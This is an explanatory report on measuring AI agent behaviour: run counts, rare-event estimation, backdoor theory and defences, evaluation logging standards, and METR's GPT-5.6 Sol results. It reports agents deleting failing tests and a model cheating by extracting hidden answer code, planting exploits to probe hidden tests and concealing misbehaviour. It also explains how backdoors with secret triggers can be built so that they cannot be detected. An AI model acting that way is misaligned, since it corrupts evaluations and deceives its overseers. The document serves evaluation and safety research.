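If suitable tasks already exist and each run costs the same, one run on each of many tasks gives the most precise score for new tasks. Writing and checking a new task can cost far more than another run, though. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per task that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget:

K = √((σ²_run / σ²_task) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run))

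In the 100-task example, the ratio of the variances is 0.15 / 0.09, or 1.67. If a new task costs 15 times as much as a run, the best choice is five runs per task.

The evaluator needs a pilot to estimate the two variances, because a single run per task cannot separate them. Zhou and colleagues suggest two or three runs per task. The formula does not account for differences between sessions, so the evaluator should also spread the runs over several days and record when each took place.

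## Whether repeated testing can characterise a model completely

For one yes-or-no behaviour under fixed conditions, an evaluator can estimate the rate as closely as they want by doing more runs. Hoeffding's inequality says how many runs are enough, whatever the true rate is:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here p is the true rate, p̂ is the share of n independent runs in which the behaviour occurred, and ε is the error the evaluator will tolerate. For an error of 2 points at 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05, so n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.02²), or about 4,600. With that many runs of the login task, the evaluator can estimate how often the agent deletes a failing test to within 2 points, with 95% confidence. The normal approximation gives only 2,400 runs, but it doesn't guarantee that confidence level, whereas Hoeffding's figure does. Halving the tolerated error quadruples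 the number of runs required.

The same runs can measure many behaviours at once. The chance that at least one of k estimates is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the 40 in the formula becomes 40k. About 13,200 runs are enough for 1,000 behaviours and 21,900 for a million, provided the evaluator defines each behaviour in advance and has a grader that can recognise it. Covering many conditions takes far more runs, because every new prompt or sandbox needs its own. Measuring one behaviour this closely in 1,000 set-ups takes at least 4.6 million runs.

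The guarantee also requires independent runs. Runs that share a slow server or read each other's messages on a public website provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Decisions within a run may be correlated too, so a run with 1,000 actions still counts as one independent sample.

### Behaviours that occur once in thousands of runs

An error of 2 points is far too large for a behaviour with a rate of 0.01%. If the behaviour's true rate is p, the chance that it never occurs in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, and higher rates would make such a result even less likely. Statisticians call the 3/n approximation the rule of three. After 4,600 runs without the behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,500.

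| True rate | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 3 million |

A test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. In the runs that Anthropic searched in July, the rate of incidents was about 1 in 23,500. If each run had been equally likely to produce an incident, a tester would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

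Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs takes more runs than observing it once. If the behaviour occurs m times, the standard error is roughly 1/√m of the estimate, so reducing the error to 20% takes 25 occurrences, or 250,000 runs at a rate of 1 in 10,000. For much rarer behaviours, sampling gives almost no information about the rate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that the estimate will nearly always be zero whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

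Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested how much a small sample can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models with published weights. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The corresponding figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

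Another model graded the answers, and in samples this large even rare grading mistakes matter. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would seem to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. The low figure for Olmo suggests the grader made far fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

Angell and colleagues also reduced the number of samples by using importance sampling. They steer the model towards harmful answers, sample from this altered model, and correct for the change:

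estimated rate = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the answer's probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the altered model gives it with probability 0.2. In 500 samples, the evaluator would see it about 100 times, each with a weight of 0.0005, and the average would be about 0.0001. In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. But the estimate will usually be too low if the altered model seldom gives the kinds of harmful answer that the original gives.

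Other methods leave the model unaltered. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly redirect sampling towards half-written answers that, judging by the model's internal representations, seem likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance that a few hundred samples are enough to estimate. Outside testers can rarely use these methods, which require access to the model's internals.

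### Forecasting from the worst cases in a test

A deployed model also receives queries that nobody tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst of these will be:

1. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour.
2. They convert this probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
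3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. They extend the line to rarer queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. From the first threshold to the second, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. A straight-line extrapolation assumes it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast for p is then 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

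Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from log-probabilities. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 0.5.

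The forecast assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to the model break this assumption. The method also fits a line to only ten scores, so a few unusual queries can change its slope. The researchers checked it only on deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got worse results with real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. Their forecast of the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

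They explain that the line fails if the tail of the scores is curved or if the test set lacks a rare kind of input. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a harmful request, a test with a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, while a deployment with ten billion will contain about 100. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from the same instruction, so their queries were probably more alike than those of real users, which may be why their forecasts did better.

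Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its worst cases fall on the line used for the forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. Only someone who can retrain the model can do this, and the forecast then applies to the retrained version.

### Comparing whole distributions

Repeated testing can estimate the rates of a few behaviours, but not the probability of every possible answer. An answer of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can be any of 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Almost all of them are extremely improbable, but a million runs can produce at most a million of the more likely ones. Prompts can be just as long, and each has its own distribution of answers.

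Checking whether two distributions are the same takes fewer samples than listing one, but still far too many in the worst case. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, give a test that needs about

max(N^(2/3) / ε^(4/3), N^(1/2) / ε²)

samples, where N is the number of possible outcomes and ε is the smallest difference the test has to detect, adding up the differences in probability over all outcomes. No test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With ε at 0.1 and leaving out the constant, 1,000 outcomes require about 3,200 samples, and all the texts of 1,000 tokens require about 10³¹³⁴.

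The number of samples is so large because a difference can lie entirely in rare outcomes. In the hard cases that *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes, the two distributions agree on every common outcome. The tester sees the common outcomes repeatedly but learns nothing from them, while the rare ones seldom appear twice. Higher confidence requires relatively few extra samples. According to the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), reducing the chance of a wrong verdict from 5% to one in a million takes at most about five times as many samples, and only 1.7 times as many when the number of outcomes is very large.

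Practical tests of whether a model has changed work with a few hundred answers because real changes usually affect common tokens as well. The evaluator can also reduce N by grouping texts. For example, if the only question is whether the agent deleted a test, there are two outcomes and Hoeffding's inequality applies again.

Log-probabilities help even more. The total variation distance between two distributions p and q is the largest difference in the rate of any behaviour, including behaviours that nobody thought to define. It equals an average over texts x drawn from p:

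distance = average of max(0, 1 − q(x) / p(x))

A text that is half as likely under q as under p contributes 0.5, and one that is at least as likely contributes 0. Each contribution lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, and 4,600 sampled texts are enough to estimate the distance to within 2 percentage points, however many texts are possible.

If a model's weights are published, the evaluator can get texts and their log-probabilities under p from the endpoint, then use a local copy to compute the log-probabilities under q. The evaluator has to trust the endpoint's figures. Small rounding errors also add up over 1,000 tokens, so even two unaltered copies will have a distance slightly above zero. The result shows how alike the two models are on the tested prompts, but not how either behaves on others.

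### Hidden seeds and secret triggers

An evaluator can't tell from a model's outputs whether the server's random numbers are truly random. If the provider uses a cryptographic pseudorandom generator with a secret 256-bit seed, no efficient test can distinguish its output from true randomness. If an evaluator could tell the difference from the model's answers, running the model and reading its answers would be such a test, and the generator would not be secure. Trying every seed could take 10⁷⁷ attempts.

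Nobody has proved that such generators exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist. Many ordinary generators are weaker, and an observer who sees enough of their raw output can work out the rest.

A good pseudorandom generator works as well as true randomness for estimating rates, because someone could use any noticeable difference in a rate to tell the two apart. But evaluators need the seed to predict a single run.

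A secret input is a bigger problem for testing. Suppose a model behaves normally unless the prompt contains a particular phrase of ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁴⁷ such phrases, so a trillion random guesses would have about a 1 in 10³⁵ chance of including the right one. The trigger could also be a file name, the text of a web page, or a date, which an evaluator might think to vary.

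### The theorems on undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that it can be infeasible for an evaluator to find a trigger by inspecting a model's weights. The theorems concern classifiers that a malicious company trains for a client, such as a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's decision on any input by altering that input slightly.

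One theorem shows that, as long as one-way functions exist, the company can add a backdoor to a model trained by any procedure, and no efficient tester can detect it by querying the model. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output, and otherwise the original model does. A tester without the key cannot find any input on which the two models differ. Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check but still could not produce an input that passes it.

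The other theorem covers testers who have all the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption shared by much of modern cryptography. It applies to random Fourier features, a method for training a network with a single hidden layer whose weights come from random numbers. The company follows the method exactly, except that it replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting classifier from one trained honestly.

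*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the second kind of result to deep networks. Its backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would not be enough to tell them apart reliably. The backdoor lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs that give nearly the same output. Honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but they are too hard to find without the secret behind the backdoor. The proof requires whole-number inputs, a random first layer that training leaves unchanged, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

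These results concern what a malicious trainer could do. They don't show that any commercial language model has a backdoor, and the proofs that cover full access to the weights apply to networks much more restricted than those models.

Later work has found several defences, each with its own requirements:

- **Smoothing.** Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper proposes adding noise to the input and averaging the outputs. This blocks the backdoor if the trainer can only make changes much smaller than the noise, but more noise also makes the model less accurate.
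- **Removal without detection.** Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use mathematical structure in the correct answers. If the correct answer is a linear function, for instance, then f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u). The defender can work out the answer for a suspicious input x from the model's answers at random points, most of which must be right if the model is accurate overall. Repairing a login system has no such formula.
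- **Detection in use.** Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender a full description of the model and one input, and ask whether that input is the trigger. The trigger is random, so the attacker cannot choose a convenient one. The defender can succeed efficiently if the class of possible models is easy to learn from examples. For general circuits of practical size, efficient detection is impossible under cryptographic assumptions.
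- **Reconstruction.** Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can teach another model to recognise it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

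Kaneko's result removes much of the threat from poisoned data, but the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an evaluator who has never seen the backdoor activate doesn't have. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training. Christiano and colleagues' method likewise needs the triggering input, so it suits monitoring a deployed model better than testing one before release.

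### What weights, seeds and logs add

A developer might object that these limits apply only to outsiders. Someone with the weights, seeds and complete logs can replay a run exactly on a deterministic server, so nothing about that run is random to them. Similarly, Kaneko argues that if a backdoor depends on random sampling, a defender who can observe the system running the model can reproduce any random number the attacker relies on.

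The logs cover only the runs that took place, though. The developer usually has to run the model on another prompt to find out what it would do, and there are 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, before counting different sandboxes. Analysing the weights could in principle replace some of these runs. But deciding whether any input makes an arbitrary program behave in a given way is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. A real model may have structure that makes some questions easier to answer. The faster estimates of rare behaviour already use the model's internals, but they apply only to the prompts, or distribution of prompts, that the evaluator specifies.

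Training seeds are weaker evidence than they seem, because in the lattice-based construction the company can reveal all the random numbers it used and the client will still not find the pattern in them. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that this kind of tampering can be ruled out if the client supplies the random numbers, or several servers generate them jointly, and the company proves that it followed the training procedure. Such proof currently takes a lot of computation, and an honestly trained model can still have rare behaviours that nobody intended.

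### An answer for each aim

An evaluator who controls the weights, seeds, server and sandbox can predict a single run exactly, in practice by doing the same run beforehand. If the task includes a live website or a human user, the evaluator would also need to know the replies in advance. A customer of a commercial endpoint cannot in general make exact predictions.

Repeated testing can estimate the rate of a behaviour to within any tolerance above zero, as long as the runs are independent and the conditions stay the same. It cannot show that the rate is exactly zero, because n runs without the behaviour are still consistent with a rate of about 3/n.

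Testing alone cannot establish the rate under every condition. For any finite list of tested prompts, a programmer could write a system that answers them exactly as the model does but misbehaves on some other prompt. To rule out such a system, the evaluator needs an assumption that links the untested prompts to the tested ones, such as the straight line that Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts.

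An evaluator can instead estimate an average over a specified range of conditions. They set how often each prompt, tool and sandbox should occur, draw a fresh combination for every run, and apply the same formulas. With 4,600 runs, they can estimate the average rate to within 2 percentage points. With 30,000 runs, none of which show the behaviour, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the draws resemble ordinary use, this is good evidence about ordinary users. It offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the prompt, because a secret phrase that triggers the behaviour every time adds almost nothing to the average if it is rarely drawn.

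## Recording the conditions and judging a report that leaves some out

Readers of a behavioural finding need to know which test conditions it applies to. The table shows who can supply each condition and how to check that the actual condition matched the intended one.

| Condition to record | Who can supply it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Served version, endpoint and any fingerprint | Provider | Compare answers to fixed prompts before and after the test |
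| Sampling settings, reasoning effort, output limit | Evaluator, or provider for defaults | Save raw requests, and see whether changing a setting changes the output |
| Seeds | Evaluator, if the endpoint accepts them | Repeat a request with the same seed |
| Prompts and tool descriptions | Evaluator, or provider for hidden text | Save the full text as sent |
| Safeguards on or off | Provider | Send a request that the filters should block |
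| Harness version | Evaluator | Publish the code version and rerun a few tasks |
| Container image | Evaluator | Compare checksums |
| Memory, processor and time limits | Evaluator | Read the limits from inside the container |
| Network policy and observed traffic | Evaluator or contractor | Test connections and read the gateway log |
| Time of each run | Evaluator | Compare timestamps with the provider's incident log |
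| Failed, repeated and excluded runs | Evaluator | Confirm that all outcomes add up to the planned number |
| Grader, with its model and prompt | Evaluator | Grade a sample by hand |
| Rule for counting cheating | Evaluator | Recompute the score under other rules |

The checksum matters because a container image can keep its name while its contents change.

### What Inspect logs and what it misses

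Software can fill in much of this table. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log for every evaluation. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log includes the model name, the generation settings, the sandbox type and configuration, the package versions, and the limits on tokens, messages, time and cost. It also records the exact version of the evaluation code and whether there were uncommitted changes, but not what those changes were. For each run, Inspect saves the messages, tool calls, scores, errors and retries, and any limit that ended the run.

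If someone later corrects a score in Inspect, the log keeps the old value and can include the editor's name and reason. UK AISI's *Log Files* also describes a command that turns a log into a configuration file, which another evaluator can use to start the same test.

However, Inspect runs on the evaluator's side of the endpoint, so it logs the settings the evaluator requested, and the server may have applied different ones. Epoch AI found this when it requested GPT-OSS 120B at three levels of reasoning effort through the gateway OpenRouter. One provider, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct level, and the model performed the same at all three, although a log of the requests would have shown three different settings.

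By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that return errors. If the provider changes its servers halfway through a test, the response that would have revealed the change may not be in the log. Evaluators can turn on logging for every call, but this takes more storage.

The sandbox configuration can show which image and network rules the evaluator requested, but not what the image contained when the test ran or which addresses the agent reached. Evaluators therefore also need an image checksum and a traffic log from outside the sandbox.

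The logging code can also have faults. UK AISI's release notes list a fix that stops agent commands from bypassing transcript recording, so some earlier transcripts may be incomplete.

### What the standards ask for

NIST published a draft of its guidance, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and applies to agents as well as language models.

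In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on NIST's draft. It advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the version of the evaluation code, the prompts, and the inference and scoring settings. It also advises them to keep full logs for the tested model and any model that grades it, and to document whether the developer's safeguards were on and which settings they tried and discarded.

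Discarded settings matter because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the 100 tasks from the earlier example, runs each task once per prompt, and reports only the best score. The standard error for the same tasks was 3.9 points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the reported score would be about 7 points too high. To avoid this, the network advises evaluators to choose their settings on one set of tasks and measure the final score on another.

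The network's guidance is also voluntary. It excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so a finding such as "the agent deletes a failing test in 2% of runs" is outside its formal scope. It leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents, though it says many of its practices still apply.

STREAM, a voluntary 2025 standard for the reports that developers release with their models, focuses on tests for chemical and biological dangers. Under it, developers should state which version they tested, which safeguards were active and how they tried to bring out the model's full ability. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) classes STREAM as a partial reporting framework with no format for data from individual runs.

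The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets broader requirements. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that evaluations under the code must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must not come from a flaw in the test, it must carry over to real conditions, and someone else must be able to obtain it again. A developer could hardly show reproducibility without recording the test conditions. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds companies either way, and following the code is one way to show compliance. The full reports go to the EU's AI Office, so a result can meet the reproducibility requirement even if the public has too little information to reproduce it.

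Whether an outside evaluator learns the conditions on the provider's side depends mainly on the contract between them. Charnock and colleagues describe levels of access, from black-box to white-box, that the two sides can use as terms in such a contract, but nobody has to use them.

### How often published results include the settings

Reuel and colleagues collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the temperature and output limit and, for agent benchmarks, the harness, evaluation plan and limits on each run. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The temperature was missing for 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, the evaluation plan and run limits were always missing.

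Developers left out more of the basic settings than outside evaluators did. Both had reported results for 180 of the same pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' entries for those pairs contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures probably overstate how much evaluators leave out. Reuel and colleagues took their data from leaderboards, evaluation software and contributors, so they may have missed settings that a developer reported only in an appendix. Some endpoints do not let customers choose a temperature. The 100% figure for agent benchmarks may arise because the usual data formats have no field for the plan and limits. But the checklist omits seeds and hardware, so a result reported with every setting on the checklist might still be impossible to repeat exactly.

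Missing settings would matter less if several groups had measured each result independently. But 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. More than one organisation reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold.

### How a missing condition weakens a claim

Suppose a report states that an agent deleted a failing test in 2% of runs, but omits the system prompt. The report still shows that the model can do this, because one authentic transcript is enough. Other claims are harder to support:

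- **Cause.** The reader cannot attribute the deletions to the model's training, because the prompt may have told the agent to make the tests pass at any cost.
- **Deployment.** The 2% may not apply to a product with a different prompt, different tools and safety filters.
- **Reproducibility.** If another evaluator measures 0.5%, nobody can tell whether one of them made a mistake or they used different prompts.

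A missing seed matters less here, because other evaluators can still estimate the rate without it.

Readers can also compare two models' scores without a full description of the harness, if the evaluator used the same one for both. But identical conditions sometimes favour one model. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on the benchmark tau-bench through the company's own interface than through the standard one. An evaluator who used the standard interface for every model would have underestimated MiniMax's model.

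Sometimes an omission makes little difference. Popular programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, have different prompts and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. A missing temperature is therefore a minor problem for that model's GPQA-Diamond score, but it could be a serious one for a refusal rate, which may change a lot with temperature.

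### Calculating bounds for lost runs

Readers can sometimes calculate how much missing information could change a result. Suppose an evaluator plans 1,000 runs, of which 600 succeed, 340 fail and 60 end in server errors. If none of the lost runs would have succeeded, the success rate is 60%. If all of them would have, it is 66%. In general,

s ≤ success rate ≤ s + m

where s is the share of planned runs that succeeded and m is the share that the evaluator lost.

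Leaving out the lost runs gives a success rate of 600 / 940, or 63.8%. That figure is right only if the lost runs would have succeeded as often as the others. If server errors mostly affect long runs on hard tasks, the true rate is probably lower.

The reader also needs to know what the 60% is a percentage of. If it is the success rate among completed runs, and the evaluator lost 6% of the planned runs, the success rate across all planned runs could be anywhere from 56.4% to 62.4%. In both cases, chance variation between runs adds uncertainty.

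The same calculation works for missing tasks, such as the 23 of 500 problems that OpenAI left out when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A score of 70% on the other 477, for example, would mean between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set.

Lost runs are a bigger problem for a claim that something never happens. If the agent deletes no tests in 940 completed runs, the rule of three puts the rate below about 0.3%. But if it deleted a test in all 60 lost runs, the rate over all 1,000 would be 6%. That is very unlikely if random server errors ended the runs, but more plausible if a safety filter did, because the filter may respond to the behaviour the evaluator is trying to count.

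### METR's three results for one model

In June 2026, METR had a similar problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, because the result depended on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

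METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task does not allow. It normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but it also reported the results under two other scoring rules.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

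A simplified example shows how the rule can make such a large difference. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks without cheating. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds legitimately in 40% of runs, cheats in 30% and fails in the other 30%. Suppose its success rate falls by the same number of percentage points each time task length doubles.

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls by 10 points each time task length doubles and reaches 50% at 8 hours. If the evaluator leaves out the cheating runs, the success rate on 16-hour tasks becomes 57%, and the line reaches 50% at about 38 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate falls by only 2.5 points per doubling, and the line reaches 50% at 4,096 hours, although no task was longer than 16 hours.

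As with the lost runs, counting the cheating runs all as failures or all as successes gives rough lower and upper bounds. Counting them as failures gives 11.3 hours, which may understate the model's ability because models sometimes cheat on tasks they could have solved legitimately. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, which reflects how well the model gets past the grader by any means. Leaving them out gives a value in between, but left METR without data for several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

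Deciding which runs count as cheating can be difficult. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the customer.

### Reasons to withhold some conditions

Evaluators and developers have good reasons to keep some information private. If test questions become public, later models may be trained on them, so the International Network suggests keeping the questions or answers secret. NIST has started a testing programme that withholds its data from models before testing, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Publishing transcripts of successful cheating could also help others exploit the same weaknesses. Developers have trade secrets to protect, such as how their servers run the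 model.

Confidentiality can also give the developer control over what the public learns. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says it had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on similar terms. When a reassuring report is published under such terms, readers cannot be sure that an alarming one would have been published too.

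These concerns do not justify leaving out everything. The number of runs, the resource limits and the share of runs with detected cheating do not reveal any test questions and are unlikely to expose trade secrets. If the prompts and container images have to stay private, the evaluator can publish their checksums, so that an auditor who later receives the files can confirm that nobody has changed them. The evaluator can also let a second organisation read the complete logs.

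### Judging METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's post also reports a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model METR had evaluated on its ReAct harness, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The post names the task suite, defines cheating and lists the access METR had, which included the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning.

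The post does not give the cheating rate, the number of runs, the sampling settings or the reasoning effort. Nor does it say which version produced the results or how often METR's detection was wrong. Readers can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol cheated far more often than the next model or only slightly more. Access to raw reasoning may make cheating easier to detect, so the comparison could be unfair if METR had less access to other models' reasoning.

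METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes the rate as the highest ever recorded among all publicly tested models, which leaves out the harness and extends the claim to tests that METR did not carry out.

METR also gives examples of the cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. If METR's description is accurate, these examples show that the model can behave this way, whatever the missing settings were, but not how often it does so or whether the instructions for those tasks explicitly prohibited it.

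The cause of GPT-5.6 Sol's higher cheating rate is less certain. METR used the same harness for every model, which is some evidence that the difference comes from the model. But METR says the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect cheating rates, and it reports no comparison with different instructions. It is fair to say that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more under METR's test conditions, but the claim that OpenAI's training made it more dishonest would need further evidence.

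The Decoder also writes that the model tried to cover its tracks during the tests. METR lists concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies, but it bases that list on its own observations and incidents that OpenAI described, and it doesn't specify in its summary where the concealment took place. A more careful version would be "METR reports that the model has concealed misbehaviour, based on its own observations and incidents that OpenAI shared."

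None of this shows how often the model cheats in ordinary use, where programmers use different harnesses and prompts and their projects may have no hidden tests to exploit. It does give them a reason to check the model's work carefully.

METR believes that GPT-5.6 Sol is not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Because METR's own measurement was so uncertain, it relies on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Anyone who repeats the conclusion should mention that some of the evidence came from OpenAI.

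Finally, METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected the model's misbehaviour and shared information about the incidents, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. The incidents show that OpenAI can detect some fairly overt misbehaviour, but the post gives no estimate of how much OpenAI misses. METR says evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to confirm that later models had not simply become better at evading detection.
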